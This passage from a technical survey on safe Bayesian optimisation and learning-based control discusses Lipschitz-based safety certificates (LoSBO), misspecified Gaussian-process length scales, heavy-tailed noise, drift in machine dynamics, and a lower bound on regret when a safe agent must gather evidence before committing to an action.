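A limit on slope is easier to justify than a norm bound, because engineers often know how sensitive a machine is to a change in its settings. In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues built LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation) on this idea. Suppose the slope is at most $L$, the noise at most $E$, and the output must stay at or above $h$. A measurement $y$ at input $x$ then certifies every input $x'$ with

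$$y - E - L\,|x - x'| \ge h .$$

With a Lipschitz bound of $L = 2$, a noise bound of $E = 0.1$ and a safety threshold of $h = 0$, a measurement of 1.0 lets LoSBO certify as safe all inputs within 0.45 of the measured one. LoSBO still uses a GP to choose the next measurement, but not to decide which inputs are safe. A wrong kernel can therefore slow the search without making it unsafe, and if $L$ and $E$ are correct, the safety guarantee holds with certainty.

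In the table, LoSBO was safe in every run and performed best. The test conditions were favorable, however, because the slope limit came from the true function, with 10% added. If the true slope in the example were 3, the output could be as low as −0.45 at an input that the rule had certified. Estimating $L$ from data doesn't solve this, because the measurements for the estimate already have to be safe. There is also no proof that LoSBO will find the best safe input, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect that it explores badly in some cases.

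An earlier bound by Lederer and colleagues combines a slope limit with the assumption that the true function is a random draw from the GP. As Capone and colleagues describe it, the method bounds the error on a finite grid, then uses the slope limit to extend that bound to the inputs in between. It needs no norm bound, but its probability is averaged over the functions the GP might produce, so it isn't a guarantee for any particular machine.

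For dynamics, a slope limit has the further cost that it compounds over a long plan, as it did in the ellipsoids of SafeMPC.

### A wrong length scale

The norm bound assumes the right kernel, but designers usually fit the kernel's length scale to data, so it may be wrong. Fiedler and colleagues (2021) tested length scales that were too short and too long. When the true functions had a length scale of 0.5 and the model used 0.2, every interval held. When they swapped the two values, the intervals failed more often than permitted for 6 of 50 functions at $\delta = 0.01$ and for 13 of 50 at $\delta = 0.0001$.

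A length scale that is too long makes the model overconfident between measurements. It also makes the measurements look more redundant, so the information gain falls and the multiplier shrinks. At $\delta = 0.1$, the multiplier fell from 4.20 to 3.88, although the agent needed a wider interval.

A length scale that is too short is a safer error than one that is too long, but it requires a larger norm bound $B$. The 2021 paper omits this correction and states that the confidence bound holds without any change. However, the same function has a larger norm under the shorter length scale. For example, a single bump with norm 1 at length scale 0.5 has a norm of about 1.36 at 0.2. To be safe, the designer should multiply $B$ by $\sqrt{0.5/0.2}$, or about 1.6, for one input, and by about 16 for six inputs.

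The way researchers generate test functions can hide these failures. Fiedler and colleagues found the excess failures only when they built functions from a special set of basis functions. Functions built as weighted sums of kernels, a common method, passed every time. They also proved a wider bound that tolerates a wrong kernel. It held in every repetition, but its interval had an average width of about 95, while a function with a norm of 2, like their published example, always stays between −2 and 2.

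In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt with a length scale four times too long. They report unsafe measurements in 12.57% of all runs, but in only 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures contradict each other, since the overall rate can't exceed the rate for the worst function. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale made little difference to performance.

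Capone and colleagues tested fitted length scales on real data, including the robot-arm recordings on which Rasmussen and Williams had found a GP to be the most accurate model. With the usual fitting method, 97% to 98% of the test measurements fell outside the model's interval of 1.4 standard deviations. With well-calibrated Gaussian errors, about 16% would fall outside it. Part of the excess may be sensor noise, because the test compared noisy measurements with an interval for the underlying function, but accurate predictions clearly did not guarantee reliable error bars.

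Their repair computes a range of plausible length scales and takes the error bars from the shortest. This cut the failures on the robot arm to between 1% and 8%. It helped less on a dataset of house prices, where failures fell from 41% to 19% with 50 training points. In 100 simulations of a one-joint robot arm with only ten data points, the controller based on the repaired error bars reached the required accuracy, while the one based on the ordinary GP did not. But the multiplier in their theorem was too large to be practical, so they used 1.4 here as well, and the theorem does not cover these results.

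### Curves, impacts, outliers and wear

For a linear model, the corresponding mistake is to trust its predictions where the system is no longer close to linear. Gravity pulls a pendulum back in proportion to the sine of its angle, which is nearly linear for small angles. Suppose an agent records 10,000 measurements of the sine at angles of up to 0.1 radians, with a noise standard deviation of 0.01. Least squares gives a slope of 0.999 with a standard error of 0.0017. At 1 radian the model predicts 0.999, but the sine is 0.841, an error of about 90 standard errors. More data from small angles would reduce the standard error without correcting the prediction.

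Designers usually treat the curvature that a linear model misses as a bounded disturbance. Fiedler and colleagues did this in 2021 for a simulated mass on a spring, which they modelled as a linear system plus an unknown force that depends on the speed. At first, they assumed only that the force lay between −7 and 7. A GP with 100 measurements narrowed this range, so a controller that planned nine steps ahead could use much more of the permitted region, with a guarantee of 99.9%. The force was a random function whose kernel and norm were known, so the test did not show what happens if the bound on the remainder is wrong. Linearisation can also make an agent too cautious, as with the Hopper robot that stood still under its shield.

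Impacts violate both smoothness assumptions, a bounded RKHS norm and a bounded slope. When a falling foot is just above the floor, a millimetre of height can change whether it lands before the next time step, so the next velocity jumps as the height varies. Under a squared-exponential kernel with unit variance and length scale, a function that rises by 1 over a distance of 0.01 must have a norm of at least 100, and one that does so over 0.001 must have a norm of at least 1,000. A function with a true jump has neither a finite norm nor a bounded slope, so GP bounds and LoSBO don't apply to it. A designer can forbid contact or fit a separate model to each side of the impact.

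Heavy-tailed noise mainly affects guarantees against rare failures. Suppose a designer assumes Gaussian noise, but the noise follows a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance. A margin set for a 5% failure rate then fails only about 3% of the time, but one set for a 0.1% failure rate fails about 0.6% of the time. A short test could easily miss these rare failures and make the controller look safer than it is.

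*On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (2026) extends the confidence bounds to non-Gaussian noise, and *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (2025) assumes only one thing about the noise, that its total energy is limited. Both still assume a known norm bound. The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) mentions a looser bound, based on the Student-t process, that handles outliers better.

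A GP also assumes that the function stays the same while the agent learns. Suppose a hundred measurements at one input, with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, have reduced the model's standard deviation to 0.01. Then a bearing wears and the true value shifts by 0.1. After ten more measurements, the prediction has moved by only 0.009 and is still off by more than nine of the model's standard deviations, so even error bars with a multiplier of 6.5 miss the true value. The agent can give old data less weight, but then its error bars stay wider even when nothing has changed.

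### What a designer can check

Defenders of these methods reply that a stated assumption can at least be checked. In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues pointed out that every quantity in the theoretical multiplier has a clear meaning, whereas nobody can derive a constant such as 2 from a machine's properties. According to the overview by Schoellig and colleagues, reinforcement learning without a dynamics model has no built-in guarantee, so it provides no number to check against measurements.

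If the lower limit on the norm exceeds $B$, then $B$ is too small. If two measurements differ by more than $2E$ plus $L$ times the distance between their inputs, then the limit on slope or noise is too small. An agent can also count how often its predictions miss. In the example of the worn bearing, the ten new measurements differ from the old prediction by 0.1 on average, about three times their standard error, so a monitor would probably detect the change.

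This is a good argument for stating assumptions, but it does not justify the norm bound. These checks can refute an assumption but cannot confirm it. In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues concluded that safety should rest only on assumptions that practitioners can interpret and connect to what they already know. Limits on slope and noise meet that standard better than a norm bound does.

A monitor also needs time. The worn bearing took ten measurements to show up, and the agent was acting on a wrong model throughout.

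### Evidence before commitment

*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) studies cases in which an agent cannot learn in time which of several models is true, but must be safe under all of them. The agent commits when it takes an action that would leave it no safe way to continue if one of these models were true. It gets the next measurement only after this action, too late to justify it.

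Suppose a motor is either healthy or worn. At each step the agent chooses a command $u$ between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of $u$. A worn motor heats up by $u^2$ and fails once its total heating exceeds 2, while a healthy one does not heat up. After each command the agent reads a noisy sensor, whose reading has mean $u$ if the motor is worn and 0 if it is healthy, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases.

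Over 1,000 steps, full power earns a reward of 1,000 on a healthy motor, while an agent that stays within a worn motor's heat limit can earn at most 45. If the agent may damage a worn motor with a probability of at most one in a million, it needs about 13.8 units of evidence to exceed that limit with near certainty when the motor is healthy. Evidence here is the expected log-likelihood ratio between the two models. Each command $u$ provides only $u^2/2$ units, so the commands that stay within a worn motor's heat limit provide at most 1 unit in total.

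Smaller commands don't help, because they produce less evidence as well as less heat. By Saligrama's theorem, a safe agent with a healthy motor has at most about a 9.5% chance of ever using full power, so its expected reward is at most about 136. In a longer run the agent has more to gain, but the available evidence stays the same, so regret grows in proportion to $T$.

Saligrama proves the same for a linear system with quadratic cost, in which the agent does not know which of two actions uses up a hidden safety margin. This is consistent with the $\sqrt T$ results for the constrained LQR, where safe control keeps producing information about the unknown matrices. For example, Schiffer and Janson's safety corrections separated $a$ from $b$. Knowing that the dynamics are linear is therefore not enough for low regret if the informative actions use up a margin that never recovers.

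Changes to the machine or its sensors can remove the obstacle. If the motor cools by 0.1 per step, the agent can safely collect up to 51 units of evidence in 1,000 steps, and it can reach the required 13.8 in roughly a quarter of the run. A sensor that measures accumulated heat helps more. After test commands that would heat a worn motor by 1, the two models' predictions for every later reading differ by 1, even with the motor switched off. Each reading then adds half a unit of evidence, so about 28 readings are enough. The original sensor shows only the effect of the current command, so the same test commands would provide at most half a unit in total.

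Some safe actions are informative by themselves. In Saligrama's example, a car repeatedly starts from the same place, drives towards a wall and brakes fully. Every safe stop measures the strength of the brakes and uses up nothing, so a cautious learner achieves regret of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. The learner still needs a margin for error, because a car that chose its speed from its best estimate alone would stop too late half the time, however many stops it had recorded, although it would overshoot by less as the stops accumulated.

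The lower bound on regret depends on requiring the chance of any safety violation to be tiny under every plausible model. The theorem does not cover a requirement that only limits the total number of violations, because the agent may then use some of the permitted violations to find out which model is true.
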